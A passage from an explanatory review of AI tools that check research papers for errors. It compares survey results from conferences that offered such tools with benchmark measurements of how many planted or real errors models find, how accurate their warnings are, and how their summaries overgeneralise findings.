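The ICML figure for "very or mostly helpful" is 73.3% in the blog post and 90.7% in the paper, and neither gives a reason for the difference. The paper's figure is based on fewer responses (733, against 869 in the blog post), perhaps because it left out people who had not agreed to publication, as the STOC blog post did. But leaving out responses cannot increase the number of satisfied people, and 90.7% of 733 is about 665 people, while 73.3% of 869 is about 637. The other figures that appear in both sources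 hardly differ, so the paper probably counted an additional answer, such as "somewhat helpful", unless one of the two figures is wrong. Until the team explains the difference, 73.3% is the more cautious figure to quote.

The STOC figure for helpfulness also varies: it is 97% in the original blog post, 94% in the conferences' later announcements and 92.7% in the paper. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a study of computer architecture papers, cites 92.1% as the share who found the feedback helpful, but 92.1% was the share at ICML who would use PAT again.

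### Later use at NeurIPS and ICLR

NeurIPS offered a revised PAT for its 2026 conference. In response to complaints from ICML authors, Google had improved PAT's search and fact-checking and added an agent that reads related work. The reports now also included an analysis of the paper's strengths and weaknesses, which is closer than a list of errors to the judgement that ICML did not let reviewers delegate. Authors could run each paper through PAT only once, so they could not use it to check their corrections. The organisers warned that papers submitted in the last day or two might get less computing, which would make their checks shallower.

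The only published result from NeurIPS seems to be that 54.4% of respondents "reported an improvement in performance". This figure comes from an announcement by ICLR, a third large machine learning conference. The announcement does not define performance or give the number of respondents. "Performance" could refer to the papers, their later review scores, or PAT itself compared with an earlier version, so the figure can't be compared with those from STOC and ICML. ICLR offered PAT to its own authors from September 11 to 18, 2026, and its organisers have promised to publish their own survey results.

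### The AAAI-26 review system

AAAI, another large AI conference, made AI reviews an official part of its 2026 review process. Every paper that entered full review in the main track received one clearly labeled AI review and at least two human ones. The system was used to review other people's work, but authors also received its reports, and researchers might use a similar system on their own drafts.

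Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, explain how it worked. PAT divides a paper by its pages, while the AAAI system divided the review by question. Software first converted each PDF into text with readable formulas and tables, because early tests on the PDF alone had led the model to misread them. GPT-5 then worked through five stages, with the results of earlier stages available to later ones:

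- Story: whether the problem is well defined and the evidence supports the main claim
- Presentation: whether a researcher can follow the paper
- Evaluations: whether the datasets, comparisons and statistics are adequate
- Correctness: whether the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables are right
- Significance: how the work compares with earlier publications

The model could write and run Python code in the evaluations and correctness stages, for instance to test a formula with numbers, and could search the web in the significance stage. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and factual problems, and revised it. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

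The system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day. Each review cost under $1, which OpenAI covered with donated credits. The system outperformed a single prompt at finding errors that the team had planted in published papers. The team also checked all 1,356 citations in 100 reviews and found one real problem, a citation that gave the wrong venue for a genuine paper.

None of the five stages dealt with ethics. A second model read the finished reviews and flagged possible ethical concerns, among other things, for people to inspect. The people checking these flags found a few concerns, including possible violations of software licences and a dataset that might reveal people's identities. The second model did not see the papers, so it had little chance of catching an ethical problem that the review had not mentioned.

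The survey drew 5,834 responses, each about a particular review. Of these, 2,009 were about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. Of the people who rated AI reviews, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, on a scale from −2 to 2, was 0.67 points for accurately identifying technical errors. Respondents rated the AI reviews worse on the other three criteria, which were overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

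Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, possibly because the human reviews came with ratings and the AI reviews did not. Authors may find criticism easier to appreciate when it doesn't come with a low score.

Two of the questions went only to committee members, meaning reviewers and the senior people who oversee them. Of these, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns that a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Biswas and colleagues conclude that AI and human reviewers have complementary strengths, which is a reason for an author to ask a colleague to read the draft as well. These answers are impressions of what another human might have noticed, so the percentages do not measure how often the AI found or missed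 errors.

Most committee members (55.6%) said that the AI review had not changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 13.8% said it had. Among authors, 34.4% agreed that the AI review had raised important points that the human reviews omitted, and 37.6% disagreed.

Other organisations are following. Under the 2027 *Call for Papers* of AISTATS, a statistics and machine learning conference, authors are scheduled to receive an AI review with the human reviews in November 2026. Times Higher Education's *Google DeepMind and Springer Nature to create AI peer review tool* (2026) reports that the two companies are developing a tool to relieve the strain of growing journal submissions.

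### What satisfaction surveys cannot show

All of these surveys were voluntary. ICML received 869 responses for about 4,500 papers, a response rate of roughly 19% if each response concerned a different paper. About 637 of the responses called the feedback very or mostly helpful. The true share would be 14% if all non-respondents disagreed and 95% if they all agreed. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't show where the true share falls between them. Authors had an obvious reason to reply if PAT had caught a serious problem in their paper, or if they had wasted time on a false alarm.

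Goldberg and colleagues looked for this kind of bias at NeurIPS by comparing the expectations of people who later answered the second survey with those of people who did not. They found no substantial difference. This is some reassurance, but the second survey measured people's experiences, which could still have differed between the two groups.

Authors can also misjudge the warnings. An author who accepts a false alarm may rewrite a correct passage and report that the tool improved the paper. Authors may also dismiss a valid objection as a hallucination because they misunderstand it, which makes the tool look less accurate than it is. Even the new experiments at ICML are ambiguous, since some may have exposed a mistake while others may only have preempted a reviewer's request.

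The most serious gap is in measuring recall, because users can't report errors that both they and the model missed. The psychologist whose model found three of five real errors fixes those three and rates the report "very helpful". The rating would be the same if the draft had twenty more errors that nobody had noticed. A tool that reliably finds easy mistakes but misses all the deep ones could therefore earn excellent ratings.

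There was no comparison group either. Authors often reread their papers just before a deadline, and some would have found the same mistakes without help. Goldberg and colleagues call for randomised experiments. A conference could, for example, offer a tool to a random half of the authors who ask for it and compare the submitted papers. Experts would still have to look for the remaining errors, without knowing which authors had used the tool.

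## How many technical errors the checks find

Testing a model on papers with known errors shows how many it misses, including errors the author also missed, which surveys cannot count. In published tests, recall (the share of known errors found) runs from under 1% to about 90%, and results for a single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, span most of that range. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and used a one-sentence prompt to ask the model for a referee report. It found 11.9% of the errors. Jayaram and colleagues gave it mathematics and computer science papers with known errors in their proofs. It found 55.2% of these errors with a single prompt and 89.7% as part of Google's PAT.

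So the choice of model explains only part of the range in recall, which also depends on the kind of error, the wording of the request and how strictly a grader matches warnings to known errors.

### Natural errors

Son and colleagues call their collection of acknowledged errors SPOT. Of its 91 errors, 37 are in equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated figures and 18 are values that differ between the text, tables and figures. The other nine concern statistics, materials or the set-up of an experiment. In spring 2025 the team gave ten models the text and images of each paper and asked for every error and its location. An error counted as found only if the model gave the right location and GPT-4.1 judged that the model's description matched the known error. OpenAI's o3 had the highest recall, 21.1%. (The 18.4% quoted earlier is a second measure from the same runs.) Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 10.1%,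 and no other model exceeded 6%.

Experts then looked closely at two of the papers. One, a mathematics paper, had been withdrawn because of a gap in the arguments for two theorems. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro criticised only its third section, the one part the gap did not affect. The other, a materials science paper, had mislabeled samples in its figures, which any attentive reader would notice. o3 missed this and instead reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations. Both were correct, since one was the concentration before mixing and the other after.

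Zhang and Abernethy measured much higher recall at about the same time. They used 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv, an online research archive, because of critical errors. About half were in mathematics and most of the rest in physics. When asked for up to five problems per paper, o3 named the error behind the withdrawal in 48.2% of cases. Recall was probably higher largely because of the choice of papers, since o3 was far better at proofs than at figures. The graders also had no separate rule about the error's location.

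The choice of grader mattered even more. The 48.2% counts only papers on which both graders, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, recorded a match. The result would have been 50.2% with o3 as the only grader and 80.4% with Gemini. Gemini was sometimes far too generous. In one case, the author had withdrawn a paper over an error in equation 13, and a checker reported a missing factor in an equation without a number. Gemini accepted this as a match on the grounds that the equation was "extremely likely" to be number 13.

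PAT's 89.7% was measured on part of SPOT, consisting of 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 errors in equations or proofs. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors, and PAT, running on the same model, found 26. In one paper, Gemini accepted a false claim about maps between operator spaces when given a single request. PAT constructed a counterexample to the claim, which invalidated the paper's main theorem.

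Jayaram and colleagues list SPOT's original 21.1% beside these two results but warn that the figures are not directly comparable. Their grader accepted any warning that was logically equivalent to the known error, whereas Son and colleagues required the right location. A member of Jayaram's team audited every grade. The sets of errors also differed. The 21.1% covers all of SPOT, including the 27 duplicated figures, none of which o3 found. On the 48 SPOT errors that a reader can detect from the text alone, o3's recall was 34.6%. Much of the difference between 21.1% and 55.2% may therefore come from easier grading and a more favourable set of errors, and the rest from better models.

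The rise from 55.2% with a single request to 89.7% with PAT is firmer evidence, because the papers, the model and the grader stayed the same. But the sample has only 29 errors, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 38% to 72% for the single request and about 74% to 96% for PAT. PAT also searches the web in its last step, and a notice explaining why the authors withdrew a paper may well be online. Zhang and Abernethy gave their models no web access for this reason.

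Without a count of false alarms, it is also unclear whether PAT gave the true warning in a list of five items or fifty, and a longer list is more likely to include it. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that one model call on every paper submitted to arXiv would have caught more than half of these errors before the papers appeared. The call would probably have flagged those errors, but the papers' authors would still have had to pick out the true warnings and believe them.

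### Seeded errors

Seeding errors in papers gives testers larger samples. *FLAWS* contains 713 paper-error pairs, all made from papers accepted at ICML in 2025. The testers had Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 rewrite passages so that one of the paper's central claims no longer held, and they filtered out trivial edits. Five models from 2025 then ranked the passages most likely to contain an error, and a model got credit if the altered text was among its top choices.

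GPT-5 did best, finding 19.2% of the errors with three guesses and 39.1% with ten. An author who read only its top three guesses would therefore have missed about half of the errors it found. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained much less from the extra guesses, rising from 15.7% to 19.8%. The filter makes all these figures lower than they would be for a random mix of slips and serious faults.

Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI-26 review system on a wider range of errors. They had a model insert 783 errors into copies of papers from the previous year's conference, one error per copy. Another model then judged whether the finished review explicitly identified the error. They compared the system with a review generated from a single prompt.

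| What the error affects | Errors | Single prompt | Multi-stage system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story (the problem and the support for the main claim) | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations (experiments and comparisons) | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness (equations, proofs, algorithms) | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance (relation to earlier work) | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

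With a single prompt, a model is much more likely to flag a wrong equation than to flag evidence that doesn't support the main claim. The multi-stage system removed most of that difference.

It also left some of its own findings out of the final review. The stage that dealt with significance identified 53% of the errors in that category, but only 45% appeared in the final review. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes another review system that also recorded some errors in its working log and then omitted them from the review. If a tool lets an author see the intermediate reports, they are worth reading.

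Adding stages to a check does not always help, but it did in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, where Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors with a single prompt and 71.6% inside OpenAIReview, an open-source checker that reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims. The summary seems to help most with faults that stretch across a paper. The share of reasoning errors found rose from 36.8% to 68.4%, while the gain for small changes to formulas was smaller.

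But another multi-stage checker, called coarse, did worse than a single prompt with all four of the cheaper models that the team tried in it. With Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, recall was 31.4% with a single prompt and 12.8% with coarse. Coarse's final editorial pass removes comments, and it may have removed some correct warnings.

Models write many of these seeded errors, and a model may be good at finding the sort of error that models produce. *SciReview* avoids this by having experts in each field write the research text and then plant a few conceptual errors that look plausible in context. It excludes errors that a reader could catch by looking up a fact. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, but no model found every error in more than one text. When a single false alarm disqualified a run, GPT-5.4's score dropped to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 45%. The model that finds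 the most errors may therefore be the wrong choice for an author with little time to check warnings.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* reports a similar trade-off for its psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 planted errors, the most of any system, but wrote 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Reviewer3, a commercial tool, found 30 errors with 125 comments. Systems that wrote more comments generally found more planted errors. Nobody checked whether the comments about other problems were right, so the test cannot show whether those systems were better at spotting errors or just wrote more comments.

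Newer models were not always better on those papers. Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 errors and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 60, though a sample of 100 is too small for that difference to mean much. Higher prices did not bring higher recall either. Refine.ink, a specialised service, cost about $50 per paper and found 57 errors, while GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30. However, Refine.ink found the most errors that no other system caught.

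### How the request changes recall

Zubeldia and colleagues measured the effect of the prompt separately from the effect of the model. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all posted in 2026, after the models' training data ended. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and were of four types: mathematics, numbers, citations and general faults such as contradictions. Each model received either one sentence asking for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check and how. Three models from different companies then judged by majority vote whether each report had identified each error. The table shows recall, the share of planted errors that the reports identified.

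| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Models that did worse with the short request gained more from the long one. But an author does not need all 978 lines of instructions. With a concise version, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors and 76.1% of the machine learning errors. Skepthical, Zubeldia and colleagues' multi-stage checker, found 70.6% and 76.7%, and the differences were not statistically significant in either field.

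Instructions also determined whether a model used its tools. The team ran Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a program that lets the model run calculations and fetch papers. Given the one-sentence request, the model read the PDF without running any code and found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors. Given the long instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts over the set of papers and found 61.0%. The scripts were especially helpful for numerical errors, of which the model found 91.1%.

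A more specific request also helped weaker models. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 55 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference, with 145 planted errors. Alharbi confirmed that each paper still contained the evidence needed to detect its errors. For example, an abstract might claim a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results still gave 2.25.

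When given an ordinary request for a review, the two models found 12.1% of the errors. When the request also told them to cross-check, for example by comparing the numbers in the abstract with the tables, they found 22.2%. Under the ordinary request, neither model noticed any of the reversed trends, such as a sentence saying that accuracy falls where the tables show it rising. These models are well behind the best of 2026, so the 12.1% is a poor guide to how a current chatbot would perform. The benefit of asking for specific checks has been more lasting. *ReviewerGPT?* (Liu and Shah, 2023) had already found that GPT-4 did better when asked to identify errors than when asked to write a review.

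Models may find fewer errors when they are asked for a full review. *ProReviewer* tested review systems on 115 papers, each with one planted flaw in its logic, and counted a flaw as found only if the review listed it as a weakness. The best system, which ran on a small model, found 27% of the flaws, while another that ran on a model about fifty times larger found 21%.

Running the same request again is a less certain way to find more errors. Four runs roughly doubled o3's recall on SPOT, but in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, running each newer model three times found no additional errors. Combining different models clearly helped in both that test and the one by Nguyen and colleagues. All the systems together found 93 of the 100 errors in the psychology papers, while the best system alone found 71. Nguyen and colleagues' six models together found 83.3% of the errors, while the best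 model alone found 71.6%.

Consulting more models helps only up to a point, because models share mistakes. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges that made the same errors so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes. An author who has consulted two good models from different companies may gain little from a third.

### What the checks miss most

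Models have persistent trouble with figures. Alharbi gave the models each paper with and without its figures, and they were worse at finding errors when the figures were included. With the ordinary request, Qwen's recall fell from 11% to 6% and Pixtral's from 18% to 14%. Nine of the planted errors contradicted a figure but nothing else in the paper, for example by calling a symmetric distribution skewed. Neither model reliably checked any of these errors against the figure itself. Half of the reviews written without figures still described them, so a comment about a plot doesn't prove that the model examined it.

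Son and colleagues had found something similar in 2025. When they removed the images from papers whose errors a reader could find in the text, most models did better. The exceptions, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did somewhat worse, so the images had evidently helped them.

Models also have trouble with images other than scientific plots. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 short image questions that people find easy, including ones on reading text and following objects. The models tested on it in November 2026 still had consistent weaknesses. For now, it is safer for an author to compare each figure with its caption and the text by eye, or to give the model the numbers behind the plot.

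Omissions are also hard to find, because there is no wrong sentence for the model to flag. Every system missed seven of the 100 errors in the psychology papers, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, the testers had deleted the statement about preregistration (a public record of the analysis plan, made before the study) and the assurance that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. None of the systems flagged the omission. A reporting checklist for the field helps, because the author or the model can use it to see what should be present.

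How many citation errors a model finds depends on what it already knows about the cited work. In the astrophysics papers of Zubeldia and colleagues, no single request found more than 22.2% of the citation errors, which included reversals of a cited paper's conclusion. Skepthical, which has to fetch and read the cited papers, found 46.7%. Claude Code could have fetched them but never did. In machine learning, a field whose literature the models seem to know better, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each found 57.8% of the citation errors with the long instructions and no retrieval. Results in smaller fields are likely to be closer to those for astrophysics, or worse.

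Some errors are mismatches between a paper and its code. The paper may describe one formula while the program computes another, and each can look fine on its own. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real mismatches from reproducibility studies and from problems that users had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They added 543 artificial ones and tested 22 models. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real mismatches (46.7%). Models had particular trouble with details that the paper left out, with long inputs and with papers that were not in their training data. The tested models could read the code, which a model given only the draft cannot do.

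Other errors appear only when someone runs the code or opens the data. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* (Udell, 2026), a talk about a system that rebuilds a paper's experiments and runs its released code, gives examples from two journals. In one paper, the proof uses straight-line distance but the code adds up absolute differences, and a quantity that the theory predicts will decrease increases instead. Another paper claims a speed-up of 2.5 times, but the released timings show 1.32 times. A third divides by the wrong sample count, which makes every confidence interval 41% too wide.

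Udell's group first tried the system on its own work, where it found that a mistake in encoding labels had spoiled 10 of 66 benchmark problems. Each audit takes about 40 minutes, and 50 audits have produced 1,105 candidate findings. Authors and experts have not yet judged these, so nobody knows how many are real, but the examples do show problems that reading alone would miss. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a comparable project in physics, in which an agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of the papers.

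Even an audit like this cannot find every error. If someone entered a column of scores with the scale reversed, the code will still run normally. Finding the mistake requires the original answer sheets, or at least someone who knows which way the scale was supposed to run.

### How many errors people find

A recall of 60% sounds poor for a safety check, but human reviewers often do worse. The experiment with 79 reviewers, which Kim and colleagues cite, was the work of the computer scientist Nihar Shah and his team. Makkuni (2025), in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, reports Shah's own account of it. The team planted a blatant error in one paper, a less obvious one in a second and a very subtle one in a third, and sent the papers to reviewers from leading AI conferences. On the paper with the blatant error, 54 of the 79 reviewers made no comment on the part that contained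 it and 19 thought that part was sound. Only one objected, writing that it looked "really fishy". (The account does not cover the other five.)

Shah's team also gave the papers to GPT-4, which caught the blatant error on every run but caught the less obvious one only after the team reworded the request to direct it to the right section. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey of the field, cites a result in which the same 2023-era model found 7 errors in 13 short computer science papers.

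One error in one paper is a narrow basis for judging reviewers, and they did better in other trials. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses planted in a manuscript, and that training helped little. In a well-known example, Richard Smith, then editor of the *British Medical Journal*, put eight errors into a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom found more than five.

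One of those 300 reviewers later explained in a letter to Times Higher Education why such counts can mislead. The reviewer had told the journal that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted. Measured against the eight planted errors, this reviewer's recall would be at most 38%, but a reviewer's job is to advise on whether to publish, and three fatal flaws are enough to advise against it. An author who wants to repair a draft needs to know about all eight errors.

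The best models of 2026 find well over a third of planted errors in most of these tests, so they probably catch more than a typical reviewer does. The comparison is loose because, apart from Shah's papers, the people and the models read different papers with different errors. The trials also didn't test the natural alternatives for authors checking their own work, which are having a colleague look for mistakes or rereading the draft after a week away from it.

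### What a clean report means

Recall shows how far a report without any serious warning should reassure an author. Suppose that 30% of drafts contain a serious error, one per draft, and that the checker raises no false alarms. Out of 1,000 drafts, 300 are flawed and 700 are sound. All 700 sound drafts get a clean report, and so does every flawed draft whose error the checker misses:

- Chance that a draft with a clean report is flawed = missed drafts ÷ (missed drafts + 700)

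| Recall | Flawed drafts missed | All clean reports | Chance that a clean draft is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 264 | 964 | 27% |
| 60% | 120 | 820 | 15% |
| 90% | 30 | 730 | 4% |

At a recall of 12%, a clean report barely lowers the 30% risk of an error that the author started with. At 60%, about what GPT-5.5 reached on astrophysics papers with a one-sentence request, it halves that risk. A clean report comes close to ruling out an error only at 90%, and single systems reached about that level only on particular kinds of error, such as those in proofs or numbers.

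The share of drafts that contain a serious error before the check matters as much as the recall. If that share were only 10%, a draft with a clean report at 60% recall would have about a 4% risk of containing a serious error, the same as in the table at 90% recall. The 10% figure may apply to a careful author with an experienced co-author, but probably not to someone who finished the analysis the night before the deadline.

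Real checkers raise false alarms, and some, like o3, almost always report something. With such a model, a clean report is usually one where the author has investigated and rejected every warning. If the author always judges correctly, the figures in the table still hold. But if the checker finds 60% of the serious errors and the author wrongly dismisses a fifth of those true warnings, effective recall falls to 48% and the remaining risk rises from 15% to 18%.

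Errors that the checker cannot detect affect the calculation more. Suppose half of the 300 flawed drafts have their error in the data or the code, and the checker, which reads only the text, finds 90% of the errors in the other half. It misses 15 errors in the text and all 150 in the data or code. A draft with a clean report then has a 165 ÷ 865, or about 19%, chance of being flawed, even though the checker's recall would be 90% in a test limited to errors it can detect from the text. The psychologist may reduce the risk more by spending an hour comparing the data file with the original answer sheets than by using a second model.

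## Whether the warnings and summaries are accurate

A checker that finds most of a draft's errors can still waste the author's time if many of its warnings are wrong. Bianchi and colleagues tested a checker that looks only for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a number that contradicts a table. One call to GPT-5 lists possible mistakes in a paper, and a second call re-examines each one and removes those it classifies as false. After this filtering, 316 warnings remained for 60 published AI papers. Team members reviewed them and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The checker found an average of 60.0% of the 90 errors the team had inserted, over three runs. It found 66.7% of the errors in mathematics and formulas but only 53.8% of those in cross-references.

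Many of the confirmed mistakes were small. One paper, for instance, gave 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. The team called a mistake substantive if it could change some of the results, alter the interpretation of the findings or confuse a typical reader in a way that is not obvious. Raters judged only 86 of the 316 warnings (27%) to be substantive. The share would probably be lower for a typical paper, because the team chose the 60 papers from those in which the checker had already flagged a potentially substantive mistake. The raters also disagreed with one another about which mistakes were substantive.

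Two other studies cover more fields and unfinished work. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from three AI models, which could raise at most five per paper. *PaperDoctor* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-stage checker for drafts. Twenty-five graduate students judged all 1,299 items the checker raised about 30 of their own drafts, whereas the PAT surveys asked authors about the feedback as a whole.

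| Study | Model or system | What counted as correct | Share of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Checker built on GPT-5 | Team members confirmed an objective mistake of any size | 83.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | A scientist from the subfield agreed with the main point | 86.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | The scientist also found it significant and well supported | 60.0% |
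| Lin and colleagues | PaperDoctor | The draft's author accepted that the issue was real | 70.6% |
| Zhang and Abernethy | o3 | Two model runs both judged the problem to be true | 29.5% |

Much of the variation in results comes from what the testers asked for and what they counted as correct. Zhang and Abernethy asked only for problems that would invalidate a paper, and few papers have five such problems.

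For comparison, the scientists agreed with 92.3% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer and 79.1% of those from the worst. These ratings are inexact, since two scientists who rated the same 908 criticisms disagreed about the correctness of 14% of them, about the same as the share of GPT-5.2's criticisms that counted as wrong.

About a quarter of the AI criticisms resembled nothing in the human reviews, yet the scientists rated 81.8% of these as correct, compared with 84.4% of the rest. This is evidence against Son and colleagues' decision to count every warning outside their answer key as false. It also gives authors a reason to consider a warning that no colleague has raised.

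Kim and colleagues used an AI judge to assess newer models, which avoided repeating 469 hours of expert work. Under the stricter standard, which requires a criticism to be correct, significant and well supported, the judge put precision at 93.8% for GPT-5.4, 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 59.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it put precision at 88.9% for GPT-5.2, compared with 60.0% from the scientists, so its figures are probably too high for at least some models.

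An average can also be a poor guide to a particular draft, since the share of PaperDoctor's items that authors accepted ranged from 23.5% to 97.0%. Its labels were little help in predicting which items authors would accept. It labeled high-confidence items "Error" and the others "Warning", but authors accepted 67% of the Errors and 71% of the Warnings.

### What causes false alarms

Some false alarms start with damaged text. One paper that Bianchi and colleagues checked correctly gave a bound proportional to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. The conversion software dropped the square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting 1/n as an error. In another paper, indentation showed which "if" an "else" belonged to. The checker paired the "else" with the wrong "if" and reported an error in an algorithm that differed from the one in the paper.

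A model may also report that something is missing when it is in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine particles there. The paper includes a calibration procedure for this bias, with its own equation. Kim and colleagues collected 260 comments about AI weaknesses, of which 37 described this kind of mistake. They attribute these mistakes to the amount of material, because a model that runs out of room has to summarise what it has read and can lose details.

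The software around the model can have a similar effect. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads a long PDF. Codex usually extracts the text with a command, but by default it returns only about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per command to the model. If the text is longer, Codex keeps the beginning and end and drops the middle, which the model receives only if it requests it.

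Outdated knowledge is another cause. A model's training data end on some date, and without a search tool it may assume that a more recent system or publication is made up. PAT's users often complained of this. Web search helps. For example, PaperDoctor used it to correctly flag a reference that dated OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to 2024, when the model came out in February 2025. But search can also lead a model to criticize a manuscript using evidence published after it. Nine of the scientists' comments in the study by Kim and colleagues complained of such criticisms.

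Invented references were once a much larger problem. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which at most 52% of model-generated references matched a real article. The AAAI-26 system, which could search the web, made almost no citation errors. Even a real reference may not support the objection, however. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models about 40 open research questions taken from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The answers tended to make the questions sound partly studied and to overstate what related papers had established. Readers therefore need to check any warning that an idea is not new against the cited paper.

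Models also comment on figures they have not received. In Alharbi's test, half of the reviews written without access to the figures did this. Authors accepted only 42% of PaperDoctor's comments on figures, even though it examines images of the pages, compared with 81% of its comments on experimental design. Lin and colleagues point out that models still misread crowded plots, and that much of figure design is up to the author.

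Finally, a model can read a correct argument accurately and still call it wrong. One paper that Bianchi and colleagues sampled used the letter Z for a vector of probabilities and defined it precisely. The checker still reported that Z was not a probability vector, probably because other papers tend to use that letter for something else. Better PDF conversion or search would not have prevented this. Jayaram and colleagues say that any system built on language models will sometimes reject a valid proof, and that they are still working on PAT's reasoning.

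### The cost of correcting what was right

An author who accepts a false alarm can make a correct paper wrong. If the researchers had moved the "else" in the misread algorithm to match the checker's reading, anyone who implemented their method would have written a different program. An author might also respond to a false alarm about a proof by adding an assumption the theorem does not need, which would weaken a true result.

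The suggested corrections are another source of error. Bianchi and colleagues looked at 240 confirmed mistakes. The checker proposed fixes for 207 of them and reported that it had no immediate fix for the other 33, which can itself be a sign of a serious problem. Of the proposed fixes, 157 were correct and adequate, or 75.8% of the fixes and 65% of all the mistakes.

Suppose an author receives 100 warnings from this checker and accepts every proposed change. At these rates:

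- about 54 changes repair a real mistake
- about 17 changes respond to a real mistake but do not repair it properly
- about 11 real mistakes come with no proposed fix
- about 17 warnings are false, and any change made in response alters something that was right

Authors seem to examine the fixes less closely than the warnings. When the students who tested PaperDoctor accepted that an issue was real, they accepted the suggested fix 97.1% of the time. PaperDoctor's fixes may be better or simpler than the GPT-5 checker's, but the students may also have checked less carefully once they agreed with the warning.

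### How a summary can mislead without a false sentence

A model's report often includes a summary of the paper or its known problems. Even if each sentence is true, the summary may mislead by dropping a qualification, generalizing a result from one sample, or leaving out the most serious problem.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied the move from one sample to a general claim. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes:

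- from a statement about particular or counted people to one about a whole category
- from the past tense to the present
- from a description of a result to a recommendation

One abstract reported that, among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin did. Llama 3.3 70B's summary stated that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such operations. It left out the 90-day period and the osteoarthritis.

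Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of these kinds. So did 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries of them, 46 of DeepSeek's, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of Llama 3.3's. For the full articles, the team also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries.

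Most of the models did worse when asked not to introduce any inaccuracies. ChatGPT-4o's count rose from 65 to 80 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

These counts are based on grammar, so a change from "was associated" to "is associated" counts as overgeneralisation even if the evidence supports the wider claim. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence supported the wider claims. The figures therefore measure how far the summaries depart from the papers' wording, and only some of those departures would mislead anyone.

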